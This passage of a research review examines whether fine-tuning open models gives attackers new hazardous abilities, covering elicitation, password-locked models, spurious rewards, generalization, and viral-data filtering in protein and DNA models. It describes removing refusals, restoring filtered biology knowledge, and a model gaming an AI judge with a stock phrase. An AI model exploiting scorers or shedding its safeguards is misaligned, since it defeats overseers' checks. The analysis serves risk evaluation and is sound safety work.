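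Someone who holds the objection can accept all of these results. Selecting a procedure takes 10 bits only because the procedure is already in the model. If it isn't, somebody has to provide the 3,000 bits. The experiments in which the model supplies most of the capability concern eliciting what it already knows, so the objection can still apply to teaching it something new.

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained support the view that the model supplies most of the capability, because a small set of examples could not have drawn out knowledge those models lacked.

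But the narrower objection no longer applies to every hazardous task, only to those that the unmodified model can't already do. It is also somewhat weaker when the data author has limited skill. In the maths experiments, demonstrations of easy problems helped restore performance on hard ones, so the author might not need to know how to solve the hard ones.

### Making behaviour likelier and extending what is reachable

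*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu, May 2026) proposes distinguishing the two cases by a model's "accessible support", meaning the behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, searching and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more likely, while creation adds behaviours to it, whether by teaching the model something new or by giving it search methods or tools.

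The word "practically" limits the question to whether a model would produce a procedure before the user ran out of time and money. The limit is needed because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in principle it could produce any procedure by chance.

Li and Liu show how reward-based training can produce a large improvement without extending the set. Such training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

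new odds of answer A over answer B = old odds × exp((reward for A − reward for B) / *β*)

Suppose a correct answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one and earns one more point of reward. With a penalty of *β* = 0.2, training multiplies the correct answer's odds by about 148, so it remains about seven times less likely than the wrong one. With *β* = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by about 22,000, which makes it about 22 times more likely. On a test, this could look like a new ability, although the model could already produce the correct answer before training.

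Li and Liu divide the possibilities into four:

| What the unmodified model can do | What further training has to do |
|---|---|
| It produces the behaviour reliably | Make the behaviour more consistent |
| It succeeds occasionally over many attempts | Make the rare success common |
| It can't reliably complete the chain of unlikely steps that leads to success | Add help along the way, such as search, tools or feedback on each step |
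| It never produces the behaviour | Add new information or change the model |

The first two rows are elicitation, and the rest move towards creation. This suggests testing the model before fine-tuning by having it attempt the task many times. If it sometimes succeeds, a higher score after training may only mean that the model does more reliably what it could already do.

A failure in this test is harder to interpret. The model that Greenblatt and colleagues locked to produce random text would have failed almost every time, even though it had the ability. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions are also a problem.

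The definition also depends on the budget. If an evaluator counts a short fine-tuning run as part of the budget, any ability that a few demonstrations can produce was accessible from the start, and fine-tuning evaluations would only ever find elicitation. Li and Liu accept that the boundary moves with the budget and describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single way to measure it. Their position paper reports no experiments.

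The data author's knowledge matters most when the demonstrations contain information that the model lacks. In that case, the objection is right that somebody must already have had that information.

The person who wrote the data may not have needed to know very much. Suppose the 3,000-character procedure has 20 steps of equal length, and 19 of them are already in the model. The data has to supply about 150 bits for the missing step, plus a few bits to select the other 19. The model could not do the task without the data, so by Li and Liu's definition, training created the capability. But the model supplied 95% of the procedure, and the person who wrote the data may have known only one step.

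## The case that authors, users and checkers can be different people

The second main reply to the objection is that "the adversary" need not be one person. Someone who supplied the missing step of a 20-step procedure could not have carried out all of it alone, and the person who later asks the model for help may have supplied nothing. An expert may write data for novices to use, someone may collect data that others published, several people may each contribute a part, or people may only score a model's answers.

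### One expert and many users

Suppose the master locksmith puts the fine-tuned model online and 1,000 beginners download it. The locksmith still learns nothing, but the beginners, who wrote none of the 300 answers, can now ask about any of the 300 locks. An evaluator can't use what the locksmith knew before training to estimate how much these users gain.

People already share retrained models. Wallace and colleagues note that many open-weight models have public "uncensored" versions, trained to stop refusing requests. One person does the training, and everyone else only has to download the result. However, removing refusals probably takes much less specialist knowledge than teaching a hazardous skill.

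A defender of the objection can respond that the locksmith could have posted the 300 worked answers instead. If the dataset circulates, beginners can read it, so evaluators should compare the model with the dataset. A beginner could probably find the right answer among 300 in a few minutes. The model would then add only what the dataset can't provide, such as a reply to a follow-up question or advice about a lock that isn't in the dataset.

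Someone can publish a model's weights without its training data, and this answer doesn't work in that case. A test in which experts write the data is then also realistic, because it simulates an expert who releases a model for others. It is uncertain how many experts would be willing to do that.

### Data that only needs collecting

Most specialists who publish their work have no harmful purpose, but an adversary can download their worked answers without being able to write them. So the second step of the objection, that anyone who supplies correct examples already knows how to do the task, is false.

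The published data may not look dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model could gain a hazardous ability as a by-product of fine-tuning for harmless purposes, such as general science. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (ICLR 2026) reports that fine-tuning an open model on harmless data from an adjacent field closed about 40% of the hazardous-capability gap between that model and a much stronger one.

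At an hour per paper, a person would need about 12 years of full-time work to read the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning. So although the objector can say that public data was available to read all along, a person can't use a collection that large by reading it. A fairer comparison would give the papers to an unmodified model with a search tool. That baseline could be strong, because O'Brien's filtered models did well when the prompt included the right summary. If it is, a person might gain a lot from having an AI model, and fine-tuning it might add very little.

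A collector must also be able to tell good material from bad, which is easier than writing it but still beyond many novices. Wallace and colleagues write that data for the most advanced capabilities needs careful selection by experts in the field.

More published text may not help much either. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well on biology questions. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary may therefore not gain quickly from training gpt-oss on more biology text, though elsewhere they say that restoring the documents OpenAI filtered out might help. These findings are compatible with O'Brien's results, because a model trained on half of the material can still learn most of it, while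 O'Brien's strict filter tried to remove all of it.

### What OpenAI's team achieved with collected data

The gpt-oss study shows how far a skilled and well-funded team got by collecting data. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking a closed model into answering.

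| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological risk | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
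| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better than the others |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

The fine-tuned model beat human experts on the long written answers, where the experts scored only about 20%. But it did worse than them at finding mistakes in protocols, where an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%.

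In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The fine-tuned model usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, so more expert data on cybersecurity might not have helped.

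Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other open-weight models. This strengthens their conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little to the existing risk. However, their comparison doesn't cover models released after mid-2025.

Some of the datasets probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice has, so the result is an upper bound for novices, provided the team came close to the best model it could have trained. The true figure is probably well below that bound for a novice working alone, but it may be close to the bound for a novice who downloads a skilled team's model, since that person gets everything the team achieved.

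The expert data may not have mattered much. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and the end of refusals, neither of which depends mainly on biologists writing answers. A team with less biological expertise might have come close to the same scores, which counts against the credit claim.

### Several people who each know a part

Suppose five people each know four different steps of the 20-step procedure, so none of them can carry it out alone. If each writes down their four steps and someone trains a model on all the notes, the model may be able to describe the whole procedure. The five don't have to meet, and they may not know what the procedure is for.

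Expertise is often divided like this. The expert who scored 54% on the protocol test did better than most other experts but still missed nearly half of the mistakes. For their troubleshooting test, Wallace and colleagues asked scientists with PhDs to write down protocols they had personally used that weren't available online. They collected more than 100, and probably no single contributor could have written them all.

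The objector can point out that the five people could put their notes on one sheet of paper. The procedure is only 3,000 characters long, so anyone who reads the sheet has all of it, and the model adds nothing. This is the same comparison as with the locksmith's dataset, except that the reader needs all five notes.

A reader can combine the notes into a procedure when there are only a few and they fit together. This is harder with thousands of fragments, when the reader may not know which ones belong together, or when the notes leave gaps between the steps. A model that could join the fragments would add something that no contributor had supplied. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) saw a small example of this in maths. Their model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had prepared.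 But they had rewarded it for each correct step, so they already knew the steps. Their experiment does not show that a model can assemble a procedure from fragments when nobody knows the whole.

### Scoring answers that nobody wrote

Few people can work out in their heads which two primes multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Reward-based training uses the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

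Training a model by scoring its answers can work with very little data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single maths problem. A program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the answer key. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, produced the same score.

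Another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, also worked well by itself, even though its answer key gave 12.8 and the correct answer rounds to 12.7. Before training, the model had already answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%.

One problem can't contain the methods for all the other kinds of maths on which the model improved, so most of the ability must have already been in the model. Some of the gain came from better-formatted answers. Wang and colleagues also used a training run on all 1,209 problems to help choose these two, though almost every problem they tried individually raised the score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems that the model rarely got right, so the program had almost no correct answers to reward.

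*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores had to be informative at all by training a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several kinds of reward.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points | What the scorer had to know |
|---|---|---|
| The correct final answer | 29.1 | The answer to every problem |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 | Nothing |
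| The correct final answer to one problem | 26.0 | One answer |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 | Which common answers were wrong |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | Nothing |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 | The format |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use a simple measure of how informative a checker is:

*J* = 1 − the share of wrong answers it accepts − the share of right answers it rejects

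A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so its *J* is 0. The model gained 21.4 points even though the coin toss gave it no information about which answers were correct.

Rewarding the most common answer works for a different reason. Even when that answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly receive no reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards can become less accurate in longer training. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the model's own measure of success kept rising.

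### Which models improved, and why

Random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen models much more than others. Shao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse. Training on a single problem also often failed outside the Qwen family, though Wang and colleagues reported a gain for one Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same division with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which improved substantially after training with incorrect rewards, while the performance of a Llama and an OLMo model stayed low.

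Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write out its reasoning as computer code, without running the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even when the rewards were uninformative.

This habit can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points (0.25 × 32.9). Even a rise to 100% would have added less than 12.

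One possibility is that the model had memorized the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen completed none on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized. On these, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

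Other researchers doubt that memory is the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another reasoning model. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about where the ability comes from. It uses newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of one OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. An early copy barely improved, even with correct rewards. A copy from the end of the main pretraining gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later copy, which had also trained on some higher-quality text, gained 26.8 points on average with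 random rewards.

The team then gave the last two copies the same written attempts with the same random scores. When the later copy had written the attempts, it gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Because the training material was identical, the difference must have come from what each copy had learned before.

Random scores are still a poor way to train a model. Four of the eight runs on the most responsive copy ended with scores between 59% and 77.5%, and those runs produced most of its average gain. Across 12 later copies, the average result ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Identifying the best of eight runs takes three bits of information, which a short test with known answers could provide.

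The habit, memory and strength explanations differ on how the gains arise, but in all three the model had the relevant knowledge or ability before the random rewards began. The later ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* says such gains may not be real improvements in capability, because training can simply amplify habits from pretraining. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

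This undermines the no-uplift claim for abilities that fine-tuning brings out, because someone who can score answers to problems they can't solve may end up with a model that solves them. The objector can accept that and still ask what happens when the model doesn't already have the ability.

### When the scorer needs to know the answer

If a model succeeds with probability *p*, it needs an average of 1/*p* attempts to produce one success. That is about 28 attempts at a 3.5% success rate and a million at one in a million. The scorer has nothing to reward until an attempt succeeds.

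Clay and colleagues tested this with two deliberately simple tasks. A model had to produce a particular film quotation in one and solve a single problem from a hard maths competition in the other. They compared right-or-wrong scoring with partial credit for getting closer.

| Task and model | Success before training | After right-or-wrong scoring | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Not reported |
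| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | Nearly 50% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| Maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Maths problem, same model after training to suppress the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Right-or-wrong scoring failed when the model never succeeded. Partial credit helped a great deal with the maths problem, but an AI judge gave that credit for each of five key parts of a correct solution, so someone had to know what those parts were. The objection applies again because the scoring guide contained the knowledge that a demonstration would have contained.

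Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that a model has almost no chance of producing. Their maths result only weakly supports this. The model already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts before training. The version that never solved it still failed when trained with partial credit, though it learned some of the steps. They also trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the result doesn't show that it learned a general skill.

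A scorer doesn't have to be right every time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which makes *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with accurate rewards. But a Llama model's training collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Predictable mistakes are more dangerous to training because a model can learn to exploit them. In another study, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". A scorer who can't tell good answers from ones that only look impressive may therefore train a model to produce the second kind.

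### Checking code and checking laboratory work

The case for scoring without expert knowledge is strongest in computing. A program can run another program's code against a set of tests in seconds, and can do this thousands of times. Someone still has to write the tests, and they may miss mistakes. In one study from the survey, researchers looked for incorrect code that would pass the tests in a well-known set of programming tasks, and found it for 28.5% of the tasks they sampled.

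Written answers in science are harder to check automatically. Simple checking programs recognized an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers in maths, but only 35% to 58% in general science, where people can phrase the same answer in many ways. AI judges can cope with different wordings but make other mistakes. In one case, a weak AI judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria during training. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%.

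For laboratory work, the real check on an answer is an experiment. When Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked their models with right-or-wrong marks, they checked 32,000 answers. If each check were a one-day experiment, a laboratory running one at a time would need about 88 years. Running 100 at once would cut that to 320 days but would take staff, equipment and materials that a novice is unlikely to have.

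Scoring written answers to questions about laboratory work is much cheaper than testing the advice in a laboratory. But whoever writes the answer key or scoring guide needs much of the knowledge that, according to the objection, the adversary must already have. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the advice would work in practice.

A failed experiment also reveals little about what went wrong. A failed software test often points to the faulty line, and the programmer can rerun it immediately, but an experiment may fail because of a bad instruction, a contaminated sample or poor technique. Someone who can tell these causes apart can give the model much more useful scores, but already has a good part of the skill.

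## How far fine-tuned models go beyond their training data

Each useful answer the locksmith's model gives beyond the 300 in its dataset is evidence against the objection. The evidence is stronger the more the answer differs from anything the locksmith wrote.

### Four grades of "beyond the data"

| What the model can do | Example | What happens to the objection |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of the same kind | It explains how to open another lock of a type the answers cover | The locksmith saves time at most, but a beginner gets an answer that isn't in the dataset |
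| Harder cases | It explains how to open a lock that has always defeated the locksmith | The person who wrote the data gains too |
| Other domains | It explains how to get past an alarm | The data author may need no expertise in the dangerous field |
| Facts found nowhere in the data | It gives the factory code for a lock that no answer mentions | Nobody had to put the fact in the dataset |

These grades measure distance from the fine-tuning data, but a model also draws on its pretraining. If a lock manual in the pretraining data contains the factory code, a model that outputs the code is only reproducing it. The locksmith may still learn something, so the no-uplift claim fails, but fine-tuning elicited the code rather than taught it.

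Most fine-tuning experiments test the lowest grade of generalization, because researchers use separate problems for training and testing but draw both from the same collection. Testing the higher grades requires problems chosen to differ from the training data.

### From easy problems to hard ones

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave models easy questions with answers and tested them on hard ones. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, question length and number of reasoning steps. In one test, the models were given high-school science and maths questions and tested on college ones. In another, they were given word problems with two or three steps and tested on problems with six to eleven.

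They compared easy examples with hard ones using a ratio:

supervision gap recovered = (score with easy examples − score with no examples) / (score with hard examples − score with no examples)

Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of the hard test questions with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones. The easy examples have recovered 8 of the 10 percentage points gained from hard examples, or 80%.

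For Llama-2-70B, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every human measure of difficulty. They recovered less when they were much easier than the test. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

A high ratio means that hard examples would have helped little more than easy ones did, though the model may still do poorly on hard problems. The main results came from putting eight or ten examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. When the team fine-tuned the model on 160 examples, the ratio stayed in the same range for three of the four question sets but was lower for the word problems.

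To check whether the examples had only taught the model the format of the test, Hase and colleagues tried trivially simple examples in the right format. They found that scores depended on the difficulty of the examples as well as their format. They think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and don't claim to have taught it new skills. Earlier studies of older language models found that easy examples worked worse than hard ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that newer models do better because they learned much more in pretraining.

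The researchers could not check whether the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, so some of the answers to hard questions may have come from memory. The models date from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Later work points to the same conclusion, including the 2025 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single maths problem.

Easy examples have a practical advantage for a data author with limited skill, because people make more mistakes on hard questions. Even people who have PhDs or are studying for them get as many as 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong. To simulate this, Hase and colleagues made 10% of the easy training answers and 20% of the hard ones wrong. Training on the easy data then gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard data. A data author may therefore do better by writing only examples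 they can answer correctly.

However, the hard questions all had known answers, since otherwise nobody could have graded the responses. The experiment therefore covers problems that are too hard for whoever wrote the training data, but it doesn't test problems that nobody can solve.

### Facts that the data imply but never state

A fact can be missing from every document in a dataset and still follow from all of them together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances between known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". One document, for example, gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The documents contained no other information about the place. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris, place it in France, and describe what people commonly eat there.

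The researchers hid five cities in this way and gave the model about 5,000 slightly inaccurate distances for each. These distances were all to known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't identify the hidden city from its neighbours. They repeated the experiment ten times with different code names. The models consistently gave the right answer for a city more often when asked about that city than when asked about a different place, which was the baseline.

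In other tasks, a model trained only on the results of coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased. A model trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function could write the function's formula and compute its inverse.

The method also failed often. The models never learned some of the functions, and the researchers call the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures. When the models estimated distances from the hidden city, they were off by an average of 283 km for faraway cities. They did worse on cities within 2,000 km, even though that test was barely beyond the lowest grade. This was probably because they had never had to give such short distances.

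The trained model can identify the city, though none of five thousand contributors who each know one distance could. But as with the five people's notes, anyone who holds the whole dataset could work out the answer. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one, and three circles are usually enough to locate it.

The researchers compared training with reading by putting up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. The prompted model essentially failed on three of the five tasks, including the cities task, and did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five. But the comparison favoured fine-tuning, because the prompted model had far fewer examples and the researchers didn't let it reason step by step. A current model that could reason and use a calculator would probably identify Paris.

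The hidden cities were also famous, and GPT-3.5 could already locate them, so it only had to identify which one fit the distances. *Connecting the Dots* does not establish how far such inference extends to more complex facts.

### Facts that nothing implies

Medical databases give each term a code number. The code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251, which no one could work out from the condition itself. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) used such codes to study how a model learns arbitrary facts.

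One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the codes for 800 medical terms. Before training, it prompted the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in the answers, and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right. The model's single most likely answer before training was right for 2.8% of the terms. After 20 passes through the training data, the model had learned 71.9%.

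| | Codes the model half knew | Codes it showed no sign of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Share learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Average number of passes needed | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Fastest learning in any one pass | 21.1% of the codes | 9.7% of the codes |

The more often the model had guessed a code correctly before fine-tuning, the faster it learned that code. After adjusting for how common the terms and codes are in the medical literature, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimate that the model learned codes it already half knew at about 2.7 times the rate of the rest.

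A second experiment tested whether learning some codes helped with others. The researchers trained the model on 400 codes from a database of gene functions and tested it on another 400, of which it had got 379 wrong before training. In 20 passes through the training data, it corrected only 22 of those 379 (5.8%), mostly among the roughly 40 codes it already had partial knowledge of. The gain on the other 340 or so was negligible.

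Even 5.8% may be too high, because a code counted if the model got it right in just one of the 20 checks. The researchers had also left out terms that never appear in the database's records of published findings, and those terms would probably have been the hardest. Training also made the model less reliable on gene codes it already knew. Of the 43 it knew at the start, it got 24 wrong in at least one later check, and this happened more often with codes outside the training set.

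The objection is strongest here. The database has 39,354 terms, so picking out one code takes about 15 bits. Knowing that code reveals almost nothing about the next one, which takes another 15. Specifying 400 codes therefore takes about 6,000 bits, and somebody has to supply all of them unless the model has seen the codes before. By contrast, a method for solving equations has to be specified only once, however many equations the model then solves.

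### Protein models that never saw a virus

Transfer to other domains is easiest to study when researchers know exactly what a model's training data left out. The password-locked models could transfer from maths to code only because they already had both abilities. Some developers of biological models leave viruses out of the training data for safety, so researchers can test whether knowledge of other organisms, or of other viruses, can fill the gap.

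Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the models learned to fill in hidden amino acids. Some models trained on a public collection of about 49.5 million proteins, and others on the same collection without its viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, and took out less than 5% of the collection.

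Removing viral proteins from the training data hardly affected the models' performance on non-viral proteins, but it worsened their performance on viral ones, especially in larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects, and the rankings were scored against laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The removal lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124.

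The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the roughly 435,000 viral proteins that the filter had removed. This restored average performance to the level of an unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model cost about three to six times as much as fine-tuning the 650-million-parameter model, so cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

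The recovery seems to have been genuine. After the team trained the restored and unfiltered models further on laboratory measurements, the models scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins.

The computing time needed to fine-tune a language model trained without hazardous text also costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in O'Brien and colleagues' study would cost about $50. Neither figure includes the cost of finding suitable data.

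### What transferred between proteins

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models needed data from a viral family to predict that family's proteins well. When the team left some families out of the training data for 650-million-parameter models, predictions got worse mainly for those families, so the remaining viral proteins didn't make up for the missing ones.

The team also left one virus family, the retroviruses, out of the fine-tuning data. The models recovered with just as little fine-tuning, but the scores almost entirely measured performance on other families. This run therefore shows that the models didn't need retrovirus data to recover on the other families, but it gives little evidence about whether they became good at retroviruses without it.

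The averages hide large differences between families. Retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss of skill in predicting viral proteins. Filtering generally reduced skill more on families where the unfiltered model did well, so where filtering made little difference, the model may have had little skill to begin with.

The ability to judge mutations transferred better. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, and its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training closed 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests, chosen to have no close relatives in any of the fine-tuning data.

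These percentages depend on what counts as the target, because training on the same measurements also improved the unfiltered model. If both models get this training, the gap between them narrows only from 0.116 to 0.091, or by about 22%. The filtered model apparently learned something general about mutations but still lacked much of what the unfiltered model had learned from viruses.

### Closer and more distant relatives

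Biologists group related species into a genus and related genera into a family. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used these groups in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* to measure how far fine-tuning generalizes. They studied Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

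Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all but one species of a genus, or all but one genus of a family, and tested it on the missing group. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better, and compared it with the model's perplexity on harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining.

| Group left out of fine-tuning | Sequences used for fine-tuning | Result on the missing group |
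|---|---|---|
| One papillomavirus species | 17,055 | As good as on harmless DNA, after less than an hour of chip time |
| One herpesvirus species | 2,618 | As good as on harmless DNA, after less than an hour of chip time |
| One papillomavirus genus | 17,761 | Perplexity about 20% lower, but still worse than on harmless DNA |
| One herpesvirus genus | 8,111 | No significant improvement |

The failed herpesvirus trial used three times as many sequences as the successful one, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the difference. Species in the same genus often have very similar DNA, so the successful trials tested something close to new cases of the same kind. The effect weakened or disappeared one taxonomic level up.

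Fine-tuning on a wider range of viruses also improved Evo 2's ranking of mutations, from 0.034 to 0.164 on the same scale from 0 to 1. But the original model already had some of this ability. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to its internal activity using 5,600 laboratory measurements, and the formula scored 0.159 on other mutations from the same experiments.

The same method was also tried on a Llama model trained on ordinary text. Evo 2's score of 0.159 was 52.8% higher, which puts the Llama model at about 0.10. Much of Evo 2's score therefore seems to have come from the measurements, and the rest from what it had learned about DNA in general.

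All of these scores are low. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and say the model's abilities are not easy to exploit. Maiwald and colleagues say their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

### Do skills transfer and facts stay put?

The maths and medical-code results suggest that skills transfer to new cases and arbitrary facts do not, but two of the other results don't fit this pattern. The model worked out the identity of City 50337, which is a fact, from data that never stated it. Predicting a protein's hidden amino acids looks like a skill, but it transferred poorly from one family of viruses to another.

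Both cases make more sense if transfer depends on whether the new answer follows from what the model learned in pretraining or from the new data. The position of Paris follows from its distances to other cities and a knowledge of geography. A hard maths problem often uses the same methods as an easy one. The DNA of one species is a good guide to the DNA of its close relatives. A code number can't be worked out from other knowledge, and a distant family of proteins may have so many peculiarities that learning it is more like learning a list of facts.

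This is an interpretation, because none of these studies compared skills and facts in the same model with the same amount of training. The boundary also differs between models. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi point out that a fact one model has partly learned may be completely new to another. A larger model trained on more text will probably have partly learned more facts, so its fine-tuning data will need to supply less.

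Many practical tasks mix the two. For example, the missing step in the 20-step procedure might depend on a number that people can find only by measuring it. That number must then appear in the fine-tuning data or in the model's earlier training data, even if the other 19 steps follow from general methods.

### Necessary data that the adversary didn't write

The biological studies support the first step of the objection, that someone must supply what the model lacks. In these studies, nothing fully replaced sequences from the missing family or a close relative. But Maiwald and colleagues took their proteins from a public collection, and Wei and colleagues took most of their viral sequences from a public database run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Scientists had produced these records over many years for their own research, and an adversary would only have to download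 them.

So the second step fails here, as it did for published papers. The no-uplift claim is also weak, because nobody can read 435,000 amino acid sequences and then predict what a mutation will do. The trained model gives even an expert on viruses a predictive ability that the dataset alone does not.

However, the owner may not need to fine-tune a filtered model to rank mutations, because they could use the original ESM-2 instead. This protein model, whose design Maiwald and colleagues copied, was trained on viral proteins and is free to download. Even after fine-tuning, Evo 2 only approached ESM-2's score on this task. Fine-tuning a filtered model may therefore provide almost no uplift for ranking mutations, but that is because ESM-2 is available, regardless of who produced the fine-tuning data.

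Maiwald and colleagues find their results encouraging for controls on data that isn't yet public. If a model needs sequences from a particular family, controls such as Bloomfield and colleagues' data levels could limit its abilities on that family while doing little damage elsewhere. The Evo 2 trials suggest that such controls would have to cover whole groups of related viruses, because restricting the data on one species would achieve little if anyone could fine-tune a model on its close relatives.

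## Whether data from less-skilled people can train a more skilled model

Most of the training data in the experiments so far was correct. Someone who can't get good data could still write their own, with many mistakes. Suppose a beginner writes the 300 answers about locks and gets a third of them wrong. If the model copies the mistakes, the beginner gains little. If the model becomes more skilled than the beginner, the objection that anyone able to write the data already has the uplift fails at its first step, because the training did not depend on correct examples.

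Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on the answers of a less capable supervisor and then outperforms that supervisor. The password-locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations showed a limited form of this.

### Measuring how much of the gap a model closes

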